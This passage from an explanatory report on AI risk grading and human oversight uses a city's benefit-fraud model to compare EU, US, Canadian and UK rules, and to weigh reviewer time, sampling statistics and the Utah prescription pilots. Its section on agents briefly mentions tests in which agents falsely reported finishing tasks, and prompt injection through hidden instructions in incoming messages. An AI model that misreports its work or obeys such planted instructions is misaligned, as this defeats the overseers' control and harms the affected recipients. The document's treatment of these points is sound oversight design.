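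The European Commission treats AI systems that work together, including agents that carry out linked actions, as one system for classification if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A deployer should grade autonomy in the same way. If the city added an agent that read each flagged file, wrote to the recipient and drafted the suspension, grading the original model alone would miss most of the change. The city would have to ask what would happen if nobody intervened anywhere in that chain.

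### Context

A face-matching model might wrongly match two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. To unlock a phone, it compares the face in front of the camera with the owner's. The owner chose to use it, and if it fails to recognise her, she notices immediately and can type her PIN instead.

Police then connect the same model to a street camera and compare 50,000 passers-by a day with a watchlist of 1,000 faces. That makes 50 million comparisons and about 500 false matches a day. If five people on the list walk past and the model recognises them all, only about 1% of its alerts are right. The passers-by did not choose to take part and may not know about the camera. Someone stopped by an officer has seconds to explain herself and no PIN to fall back on.

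The error rate per comparison is the same in both settings, but almost everything else that matters to the person is different. The AI Act reflects this difference. It excludes systems that only verify a person's claimed identity from the high-risk class for remote biometric identification, and it bans police from using such identification in real time in public spaces except for a few narrow purposes.

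The city can assess the context by asking how much of a household's income the benefit provides, how many days pass between the notice and the missed payment, whether payments continue during a dispute, and how long an appeal takes. A remedy should lower the grade only if it takes effect before the harm occurs. For example, an emergency payment within three days might help a household pay next month's rent, while a six-month appeal would come too late.

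Time also limits what oversight can achieve. An officer in the street has to act on an alert before the person walks away. The city can take a week to review a flagged file, so it has little excuse for a hurried check.

### Two classes, one threshold or four levels

The EU sorts the systems in Annex III into two classes, high-risk and not high-risk, and leaves the rest to judgement. This prevents anyone from lowering a system's class by adjusting a numerical score. However, the high-risk class is very broad. It includes both exam scoring and benefit-fraud detection, and most of the guidance that deployers get for systems in this class is that oversight must be "commensurate".

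The United States uses a single threshold for federal agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies using high-impact AI must follow minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, training for operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements unless they obtain a waiver.

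Like the EU draft, the memorandum applies its definition whether or not a human oversees the decision. But "principal basis" leaves more room for argument than the EU approach. If the city were a federal agency, its lawyers could say that the reviewer's reading of the file is the principal basis for a suspension and that the flag only prompts the review. Testing that claim would require checking how often reviewers reject flags and whether they ever suspend a benefit without one. The memorandum limits such arguments by listing uses it presumes to be high-impact. An agency that thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition has to document why.

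Canada goes furthest towards a fixed scale. Its federal departments must fill in a questionnaire for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current form has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, place the system on one of four impact levels. Level I (hardly any impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) anything above that.

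If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the form deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score sets the project's level, which determines the duties under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. At Levels I and II a system may decide without direct human involvement, while at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

### The city on the Canadian form

Many of the questions have the observable answers that grading needs. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives their wording. One is what share of clients the system will be applied to. For the city, it is 100%, because the model screens all 40,000 recipients. Others are how long the effects last (briefly, months, years or forever) and whether an outside company developed the system. Some answers are much harder to observe, such as whether the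 impact on people's rights is "high" or "very high", so respondents can still argue about which label applies.

The Treasury Board Secretariat's scoring rules set a maximum score for each area, and the online form assigns the points for each answer. The city's points below are invented to show the arithmetic, so a real submission could receive a different score.

| Area | Maximum | City | Answers behind the city's points |
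|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 | Serves disadvantaged groups, in a field under public scrutiny |
| System | 17 | 8 | An outside company developed a risk-assessment tool |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 | Learned its patterns from data and is hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 5 | Concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 32 | Lost income, effects that last months, every recipient screened |
| Data | 55 | 28 | Personal information from several sources |
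| Total | 169 | 97 | |

The city's score is 97 out of 169, or 57.4%, which puts it at Level III. To get the 15% deduction, it needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80% is 61.6). With 61 points, it stays at Level III. A 62nd point lowers the score to 97 × 0.85 = 82.45, or 48.8%, which moves the city to Level II and removes the requirement that a human make the final decision.

This matters more because the mitigation questions are partly about oversight. They cover whether the department logs the cases in which staff override the system, whether its records show who the authorised decision-maker is, and whether it offers training on automation bias. The city could therefore earn points for having reviewers, and those points could bring it down to a level that no longer requires them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat partly prevents this, because carrying out the measures that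 a level requires does not change the level, and only a new assessment can. It is safer to choose the oversight based on the score before the deduction.

Under the form's instructions, departments also pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. If the city had not looked into a few matters and scored 13 points lower as a result, its score would be 84, or 49.7%, and it would fall to Level II without any mitigation. When the score is used to choose oversight, an unknown should count as the worst plausible answer until somebody finds out.

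Another problem is that the impact area, which covers effects on rights, health and income, makes up only 52 of the 169 points. A system with the worst possible answers there and no points anywhere else would score 31% and land at Level II. In practice, a system with such effects would almost certainly also score points for its data and design, but harm to people still carries slightly less weight than data. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that examined the tool's scoring, noted that the Treasury Board team itself describes the tool as a work in progress. The form has grown from an older version with 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions.

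These revisions make raw scores hard to compare. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance workload tool show 30 risk points and Level I, while the backlog project that ranks recalculations received 27 points and Level II, probably because the two forms had different maximum scores. Anyone who quotes a Canadian score should also give the percentage and the version of the form.

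The Canadian form has these faults, but unlike the EU and American rules, it makes departments publish a grade and the answers behind it, so an outsider can see which answer to dispute.

### Writing the assessment down

The EU's closest counterpart is the fundamental rights impact assessment, a document that describes how a system may affect people's rights and what the deployer will do about it. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to complete one before they first use a high-risk system listed in Annex III, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The requirement also covers any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary company that uses AI to sort job applications does not have to complete one, although its system is high-risk.

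The assessment must contain:

- a description of the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- how the deployer will carry out human oversight, in line with the instructions for use;
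- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

This list puts the harms before the oversight, which is the right order for grading. For the city, the third and fourth items take the most work. "Benefit recipients" is too broad to be useful, and "risk of error" does not describe a harm. "Single parents who lose a month's rent while the city investigates" would name both a specific group and a harm.

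The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when it is out of date. It can build on an existing data protection impact assessment, and in similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment or on one from the provider. Relying on the provider's assessment needs caution, because the software company knows how the model works but not how long the city takes to hear an appeal. Article 27 does not require a score or set a point at which the deployer must stop. It also does not expressly require the deployer to assess whether the use passes the human rights test, so the city still needs its separate answer on that.

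The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method is more useful for the grading itself. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance on assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts. The assessor first examines the context, looking for risk factors in the system's purpose, development and setting, and decides whether a fuller assessment is worthwhile. The assessor then engages with the people the system may affect, and after that grades each potential harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Finally, a mitigation plan sets out how to avoid the harm if possible, and otherwise how to reduce it, restore people's position or compensate them. The assessor repeats the process when the system or its surroundings change.

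The city would gain most from the conversations that HUDERIA involves. A debt adviser could explain within ten minutes what happens to a tenant whose benefit stops for six weeks, which the benefit database does not record. However, the cost is considerable for a small office, and the method is voluntary.

### How providers and deployers assess rights in practice

In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) looked at what organisations do without such guidance. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They spoke to 18 members of the public, in focus groups and interviews, about some of these uses.

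None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly assessed data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias. Awareness of discrimination had improved since the agency's previous study in 2020, but other rights hardly came up. Nobody working with AI in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

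People who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk, and some believed that their system fell under the filter. FRA wants the filter's exceptions to be read narrowly. It gives the example of software that assesses asylum seekers' speech to help establish where they come from. A provider could call this a preparatory task, but an uncorrected error could lead to someone being denied protection.

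The interviewees also relied heavily on human reviewers to deal with the risks they did identify. FRA warns that human oversight cannot be the only solution and may not be the most effective one, especially where reviewers are biased or do not know how the system works. This is a real example of the circular reasoning described earlier, because an organisation cannot tell whether a reviewer is enough to protect rights it has not identified as being at stake.

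The study cannot show how common these practices are. The sample is small, the agency chose the countries and uses deliberately, and the interviews took place soon after the Act's adoption, when many organisations were still waiting for guidance. Some may have improved their practices since. But the interviewees had a professional interest in high-risk AI, so the complete absence of structured assessments is hard to explain by chance in the sampling.

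### How grades go wrong

Many organisations rate probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose the city gives a worrying but harmless letter a probability of 4 and a severity of 2, for a score of 8. An eviction after a stopped payment gets a probability of 1 and a severity of 5, for a score of only 5, so the letter looks like the bigger problem.

The severity numbers only rank harms. A 5 is worse than a 4, but that doesn't make an eviction two and a half times as bad as a letter. The city could number the five steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 without changing their order. The letter would still score 8, but the eviction would score 16, which reverses the ranking even though nobody has changed their mind about either harm. It is better to keep the two ratings separate, use real counts where they exist, and apply the minimum grade for harms that are grave and hard to reverse.

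An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. The model wrongly flags 3.9% of the 39,200 recipients with no irregularity. Suppose 4,000 of them were born abroad, and the model wrongly flags 600 of those, or 15%. Among the other 35,200, it wrongly flags 920, or 2.6%. A recipient with no irregularity is then almost six times as likely to be flagged if they were born abroad. The city should calculate the rate for each group that it can lawfully and reliably identify, and grade the system on the highest rate. Adding reviewers may not close such a gap, particularly if they share the model's bias, so a result like this should also reopen the question of whether the use is proportionate.

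A correct grade can also go out of date without any change to the software. Suppose the city first uses the flags only to choose who gets a reminder letter, and grades the model accordingly. A year later, a manager facing a budget gap starts using them to suspend payments, and then the housing department asks for the list. The model and its error rate have not changed, but someone who is wrongly flagged can now lose her income or her place in the queue for a flat.

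A new use can increase the harm without changing a system's legal class. The city's model was already high-risk when it only selected people for closer checks, so its class stays the same. The European Commission says that a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations. A city could be in that position if its staff started using a general-purpose chatbot to assess benefit claims.

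Canada requires departments to complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and to update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. But a manager who finds a new use for an old list may not think of it as a change to an AI system. The city could write the permitted uses into the grade, for example "to select people for a letter". It could also have each new use graded before giving the flags to another team or attaching a new consequence to them.

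## Choosing the form and amount of human review

A high grade means that people need strong protection from a system's mistakes, but it doesn't specify how reviewers should provide it. They might approve every output, watch for bad ones and stop them, check a sample afterwards, or set limits that the system must stay within. The choice determines how much the oversight costs and who it doesn't protect.

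### Gates and switches

People usually distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. "In the loop" can describe a worker who labels training data or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the terms by what happens when the human does nothing. She is in the loop if no output can take effect without her, and on the loop if outputs take effect by default but she can stop or change them.

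A reviewer can be either a gate or a switch in arrangements that look almost identical on screen. Under the city's current plan, she is a gate because no payment stops until she upholds the flag. She would be a switch if the software stopped payments whenever a flag went unanswered for ten days.

A human on the loop can act at different times:

- **In real time.** She can stop an output before it takes effect. Holding a day's decisions for release in the evening counts as real time, because she can still act before anyone feels the effect.
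- **Afterwards.** She reads logs or past decisions and changes how the system handles later cases. The person whose case revealed the fault has already received the decision.
- **In advance.** She sets limits on what the system may do, watches how it behaves and revises them. Baum and Laux count a limit that nobody can revisit as ordinary design.

One person can hold several of these positions. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change and can override the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to intervene, so she can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

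### When a switch protects better than a gate

Baum and Laux argue that a well-run switch can protect people better than a gate, even though a gate sounds safer. A gate guarantees that somebody acted, but not that she thought about the case. Someone who must click "approve" for the work to continue is also part of the process she is supposed to check, which can create conflicts of interest and reduce her critical distance. An overseer outside the process can keep that distance. Baum and Laux read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring such an overseer, who is prepared and able to intervene.

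The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a good switch against a bad gate. A reviewer who has time to read each file and the power to reject it is a good gate, and the paper gives no reason to replace her. The paper is also conceptual, with no data on how often either arrangement prevents harm. It does show that the number of humans in a decision chain is a poor measure of protection.

Switches have their own weaknesses. The harm may occur before the overseer can react. Watching a process that mostly works also causes a kind of fatigue that doing the work does not, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The system can also shape the overseer's judgment. Baum and Laux describe a hospital clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from years of the system's alerts, so she may struggle to notice the dangers it always misses.

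The gate and the switch differ most when the office falls behind. Suppose the city's reviewers get through only half of the 2,000 flags in time. With a gate, the other 1,000 people keep their benefits while they wait, but with a switch, the city suspends their benefits, even though about 760 of them have no irregularity.

Requiring human approval before an output takes effect can harm the person the output would help. If a model approves benefit claims, requiring a signature on each approval makes people wait for money they are owed. A sensible arrangement lets approvals take effect immediately, checks some of them later, and requires human review before a refusal takes effect. The aim is to set the default so that administrative delays do not hurt the people the office serves.

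In a small office, the caseworker who approves each case may also be the only plausible overseer. Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, and designing the software to show the caseworker where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark. The city could ask its internal auditor to review the pattern once a month.

### Where the law has already chosen

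Article 14 generally leaves the form of oversight open, but other rules are stricter, such as those for airline passenger screening and for Canada's two highest impact levels. The broadest EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

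The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

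Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human review for the purposes of Article 22 of the GDPR must be done by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. The article's wording alone seems to require only that a human review the decision before it takes effect, and any review might satisfy it. Baum and Laux argue that the GDPR is concerned with whether a human was present, while the AI Act is concerned with whether she was effective. Their contrast therefore fits the text of the two laws better than it fits the regulators' approach.

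The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21). It held that calculating a score that predicts whether someone will repay their debts is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given someone a poor score, and a bank then refused them a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. According to the referring German court, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

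The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score to the applicant, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The judgment also means that a score can still fall under Article 22 when an employee handles the application after the score is calculated.

Unlike the bank, the city runs the model itself, so the gap between two organisations does not arise. But if its reviewers uphold nearly every flag, the city should assume that the flag is the decision and check that its legal basis allows automated decisions. If they uphold only a third, it is much harder to argue that they draw strongly on the flag, though the Court did not set a percentage. If a software company ran the model on its own servers and sent the city finished scores, its position would be closer to SCHUFA's.

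In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would turn the right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An online lender could then automate refusals that its staff could handle, though applicants would keep their right to human intervention. The proposal is in a separate bill from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026. As of early December, it still appears to be under negotiation, so organisations should plan on the existing text.

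The United Kingdom has already changed its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what counts.

The British test is a better way to judge human review than the word "solely", but failing it has milder consequences than failing the EU's. The UK now generally allows solely automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, if the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In the EU, an organisation whose human review turns out to be a formality has broken the law unless one of the three exceptions applies.

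### Two people for a face match

The AI Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The street camera described earlier produces about 500 false matches and 5 correct ones a day. If a single checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, police will act against 50 innocent people a day. Adding an equally accurate second checker, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would reduce this number to 5.

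In practice the two checkers' mistakes will be related, because a face that fools one person is often a real lookalike. If the second checker repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 25 people a day are still wrongly stopped. The check also rejects some correct matches. If each person independently rejects one correct match in ten, the pair confirm 81% of correct matches, compared with 90% for one person.

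The second checker should not know the first checker's answer. If she receives only matches the first checker confirmed, she already knows that answer. Mixing in some rejected matches is an easy fix.

The best argument for letting the law exempt police and border authorities from the second check is that the check can cause delay. A suspect can leave a station before a second officer looks at the screen, and a border post may have only one officer on duty at night. Making a traveller wait for the second check also interferes with her freedom. Other controls may already exist, such as an officer comparing the person's face with her passport.

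However, false matches do the most damage in these fields. The Act's preamble also makes the check fairly easy to carry out. The two people may work for different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic logs can be enough to record their answers. A lone border officer could therefore send the images to a colleague elsewhere. Urgency is also a poor reason to skip the check when police search recorded footage, because the footage will still be available after a short delay.

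A national law could reflect these differences by letting one officer stop someone briefly to check her identity, but requiring a second confirmation before anyone detains her. Time pressure does not justify exempting all police work.

### Spending the city's 3,600 hours

The city has 3,600 reviewer hours a year, a little more than two full-time posts. That allows 108 minutes for each of the 2,000 flags. A manager who wants to find more of the 320 irregularities that the model misses might lower its threshold until it flags 10,000 people. Reviewers would then have less than 22 minutes per flag. Even if the longer list included all 800 irregular cases, 9,200 flags (92%) would be wrong. If reviewers still upheld one in ten of these wrong flags, 920 people with no irregularity would lose their benefits, up from 152. The number would probably be higher, because reviewers would have only a fifth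 of the time for each file.

The oversight plan should therefore include the threshold. An engineer can change the threshold in a minute, but the person responsible for the reviewers should have to agree to any change.

Suppose a careful reading takes an hour. The table compares five ways of using the reviewers under the city's current plan, in which an upheld flag stops a payment. Without a gate, a flag stops the payment by itself. If reviewers uphold all 480 correct flags and 152 wrong ones, they uphold 632 in total.

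| Form of review | Hours a year | Wrongly flagged people who lose money before anyone reads their file |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every flag | 2,000 | 0 |
| The same, with a second reviewer for upheld flags | 2,632 | 0 |
| Review of the 800 least certain flags | 800 | At least 720 |
| A random sample of 200, checked afterwards | 200 | 1,520 |
| Advance limits alone | None per case | 1,520, less those the limits protect |

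Requiring human approval for every flag suits a plan with such serious consequences, and the city has the resources for it. But it does not help people the system wrongly passes over. In recruitment, for example, a manager who must approve each interview invitation may never see the applicants the software ranked too low.

A second reviewer is most useful for upheld flags, since only those lead to lost income. The extra 632 hours would reduce wrongful suspensions from 152 to about 15 if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, or to 76 if the second reviewer repeats half of the first's mistakes. That is roughly five to eight hours of work for each wrongful suspension prevented, which seems worthwhile when a suspension can leave a household without rent money. But two people reading the same outdated record can make the same mistake, so a phone call to the recipient may catch more of these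 cases than a second reviewer would.

Reviewing only uncertain cases works well for systems that are usually right and give low confidence to the cases they might get wrong. A program that reads handwritten forms could send a reviewer the few it cannot read. The city's model is wrong too often for this. Even if all 800 flags that reviewers read were wrong, another 720 wrong flags would go through unread. This approach gives the least protection to people about whom the model is wrong with high confidence, such as a woman whose records it has merged with those of someone with the same name and birthday.

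Sampling is the cheapest way to find out how often a system goes wrong, but it mainly helps people in later cases. If reviewers checked only one in ten flagged recipients, and did so after those recipients had lost their payments, the other nine would get no review.

Limits set in advance apply to every case, including those that arrive at night. The city could bar the software from stopping payments, forbid suspensions based on a single data source, or halt the system if it flags more than 60 people in a week. Such limits take work to write and can be crude. For example, a ban on suspending families with small children would also protect a parent committing deliberate fraud. The city also can't write limits for situations that nobody foresaw.

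The city can combine several forms of review. Reading every flag and giving upheld ones a second reading leaves 968 hours. Talking for an hour with each of the 632 people about to lose money would leave 336 hours for sampling and revising the limits. With 10,000 flags, reading each file carefully once would take almost three times the hours available.

### What a sample can reveal

If an error affects a share *p* of decisions, a random sample of *n* decisions has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of including at least one instance. A sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including an error that affects one decision in 100, but only an 18% chance for one that affects one in 1,000. To reach a 95% chance, the city would need to sample 299 decisions for the more common error and 2,995 for the rarer one, and the latter is more than the number of flags its model produces in a year.

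The checker also has to recognise the error. If she recognises only half of the errors in the cases she reviews, her chance of finding a one-in-100 error at least once in a sample of 200 drops from 87% to 63%.

A random sample can easily include too few cases from a small group to show much of a pattern. If 40 of the 2,000 flags concern people with a legal guardian, a sample of 200 will include about four of them. The city should sample such groups more heavily and adjust for this when it calculates the overall error rate.

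A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. The usual upper bound is the highest error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing a sample with no errors. This bound is about 3% for 100 error-free cases and about 0.6% for 500. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation.

### Loosening review in stages: Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in the US state of Utah shows how an organisation might use such evidence to reduce human review. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue first prescriptions for acne to adults who have not visited a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne.

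Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews all of them afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. Oversight moves directly from prior approval to later review, with no stage in between when a doctor can stop a prescription just before it goes out.

Published accounts differ on how doctors review the prescriptions. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's own post, describes two doctors independently approving each prescription in the early stage, reviews at least weekly in the middle stage, and then a monthly review of a 10% sample plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one doctor in the early stage, daily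 reviews in the middle stage, and a weekly sample in the last. The difference between daily and weekly reviews matters to patients because a doctor who finds a mistake the next day can tell the patient to stop before she has used much of the cream.

If the doctors found no errors among the first 100 patients, the state could be fairly confident that the error rate was below about 3%. A clean run of 500 would lower that bound to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that:

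- each case is independent of the others;
- later patients resemble the earlier ones;
- the software stays the same;
- the doctors notice every error.

If they noticed only half, the bounds would double to about 6% and 1.2%.

The pilot's standard is looser than a clean run. According to ABC News, moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the agreement target, yet the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 10%. Some disagreements will be harmless, since two dermatologists may also prefer different creams. The requirement of no serious adverse events can miss rare harms, because a serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring among 500 patients.

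These odds may be acceptable for mild acne, but they would be much harder to defend for a drug that can cause a fatal reaction. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* likewise state that the office is less willing to test a system when the possible harm is worse or harder to undo. A pilot that misses a benchmark cannot advance, and patients can ask for a human at any time.

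The office tightened a related rule in an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. The system could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications needs its own 250. The change makes statistical sense because 250 error-free cases spread evenly over ten groups would leave only 25 per group, and the upper bound on the error rate for any one group would be about 11%. With 250 error-free cases in a single group, the upper bound for that group is about 1.2%.

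Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state's medical licensing board called in April for the immediate suspension of the refill pilot. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology, in comments on the acne pilot, that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and she questioned whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review. The acne pilot's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for twelve months and prohibits the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. This gives an injured patient someone to sue, but it does not replace review that catches errors.

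### Agents that act too fast to approve

An AI agent pursues a goal through many small actions, such as searching records, sending messages and making payments. Suppose the city adds an agent that investigates each flag and takes 40 actions per file. That makes 80,000 actions a year. With 3,600 hours for review, people would have 2.7 minutes to approve each action, and the agent would spend most of its time waiting for approval.

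Asking for more approvals can also make them worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five agent actions a day with one that sends her 500. By the 300th harmless request, she is likely to approve a dangerous one without noticing. This result comes from a model of reviewer fatigue, not an experiment on real reviewers. In a test from the same paper, people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). An organisation that programs an agent to ask about "risky" actions therefore cannot expect everyone to mean the same thing by that word.

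Several proposals from 2026 call for choosing the form of oversight action by action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends choosing among approval, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight according to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. The agent carries out routine, reversible actions and logs them. For medium-risk actions, it notifies the user, who has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. For high-risk or irreversible actions, it waits for approval. A 30-second window to cancel doesn't help a user who is in a meeting.

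*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for fresh approval of messages to outsiders, payments, deletions, permission changes and software deployments, even if the user accepted a consent screen at the start of the task. The approval request must also show what authority the user is delegating to the agent, which a bare "allow this action?" does not.

These schemes come from engineering, and they need adjusting for fundamental rights. They tend to treat reading a file as low-risk because it changes nothing. But when the file contains a recipient's medical history, reading it is already an interference with her privacy. The user who approves an action is also usually someone other than the person who suffers from it. For the city's agent, a reasonable division might be:

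| Action | Oversight |
|---|---|
| Reading the benefit file | Logged, with a regular check of the logs |
| Searching other records | An advance limit on which records it may open |
| Writing to the recipient | Approval of each letter |
| Suspending the benefit | Approval after a reviewer has read the file |

If each file has at most one letter and one proposed suspension, reviewers would handle up to 4,000 approvals a year and have 54 minutes for each.

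The Spanish data protection authority uses a simpler test, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls the "rule of 2". An agent should never have all three of these features without human oversight: it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data, and takes actions that affect people. The test grew out of a security problem, in which a hidden instruction in an incoming message can trick an agent into misusing its access. The city's agent would have all three features once it could open recipients' emails, read their files and stop their payments.

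Reviewers who approve actions one at a time still miss harm that builds up across many of them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that manages a professor's calendar. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. The professor would object to this pattern if she saw it.

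They propose writing down in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, what it should consider, and when it must hand over to a person. For the city, the document might state that the agent's purpose is to correct records, that it may not open medical files, that a late reply is not evidence of fraud, and that it must stop if a recipient mentions eviction. Reviewers then examine how the agent handled many cases and revise the document. If the agent keeps recommending suspensions for people who needed an interpreter, they add a rule about language.

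Baum and colleagues consider this an addition to live intervention and compatible with Article 14. They also acknowledge that a well-kept document can create an illusion of control, and that an unsupported supervisor will not have time for the work. Their account covers a single person supervising agents, so it would need further development for an institution such as a city. Logs can also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so the city should compare the agent's account with the payment system's own records.

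The hardest decision is when to relax the approval requirements. The Singapore Consensus would let agents earn more autonomy by demonstrating reliability, much as Utah does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that an agent can also learn from the user and stop asking about types of action she always approves. That is convenient for web searches, but risky for anything that affects someone else's rights. If a reviewer approves everything, the agent may be reliable, or she may have stopped reading the requests. The city should relax an approval requirement only after someone has checked a sample of the approved actions against the facts.

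## Enabling reviewers to disagree with the system

A reviewer may have the authority to reject the system's outputs and still approve almost all of them. She may not see the record that would reveal a mistake, may have no time to look for it, or may know that her manager dislikes rejections. The city's plan assigns a reviewer to every flag, which gives her the opportunity to disagree but doesn't remove these obstacles.

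### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the aim of reducing risk and identifies four things a reviewer needs to prevent a harm. The reviewer must have an action available that would prevent it (causal power), know that the harm is coming and which action would help (epistemic access), be able to carry that action out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

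| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How the city could fail to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | An action that really changes the outcome | The payment system suspends the benefit even after she clears the flag |
| Access to the relevant information | Enough knowledge of the case, the system and her options | Her screen shows a score but not the payroll record behind it |
| Freedom to act on her judgement | The alertness and independence to choose an action and follow through | She is exhausted, or her manager has told her to stop clearing flags |
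| Intentions that fit the role | A wish to reduce the risk, balanced against other people's interests | Her bonus depends on how many suspensions she approves |

A reviewer who lacks any one of these is ineffective, even if she has the other three. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report on human oversight of automated decisions, gives real examples. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The safety driver in the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 could have braked, but she was watching a television show on her phone. Such failures result partly from how the job is designed. Sterz and colleagues point out that if a job is so dull that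 a normal person's mind wanders, the person doing it lacks self-control in the relevant sense.

They also argue that the first three conditions are what make someone morally responsible for an outcome. An effective reviewer is thus a morally responsible one with the right intentions. An employer that gives its reviewers too little time or information to spot a mistake therefore also loses most of its grounds for blaming them when they miss it.

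The AI Act covers power and information fairly well, through the override and stop functions in Article 14 and the competence and authority that Article 26 requires, but it has almost nothing on intentions. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. The input may matter more for the city, because a flag based on an outdated payroll record can look correct to a reviewer who hasn't checked the record's date.

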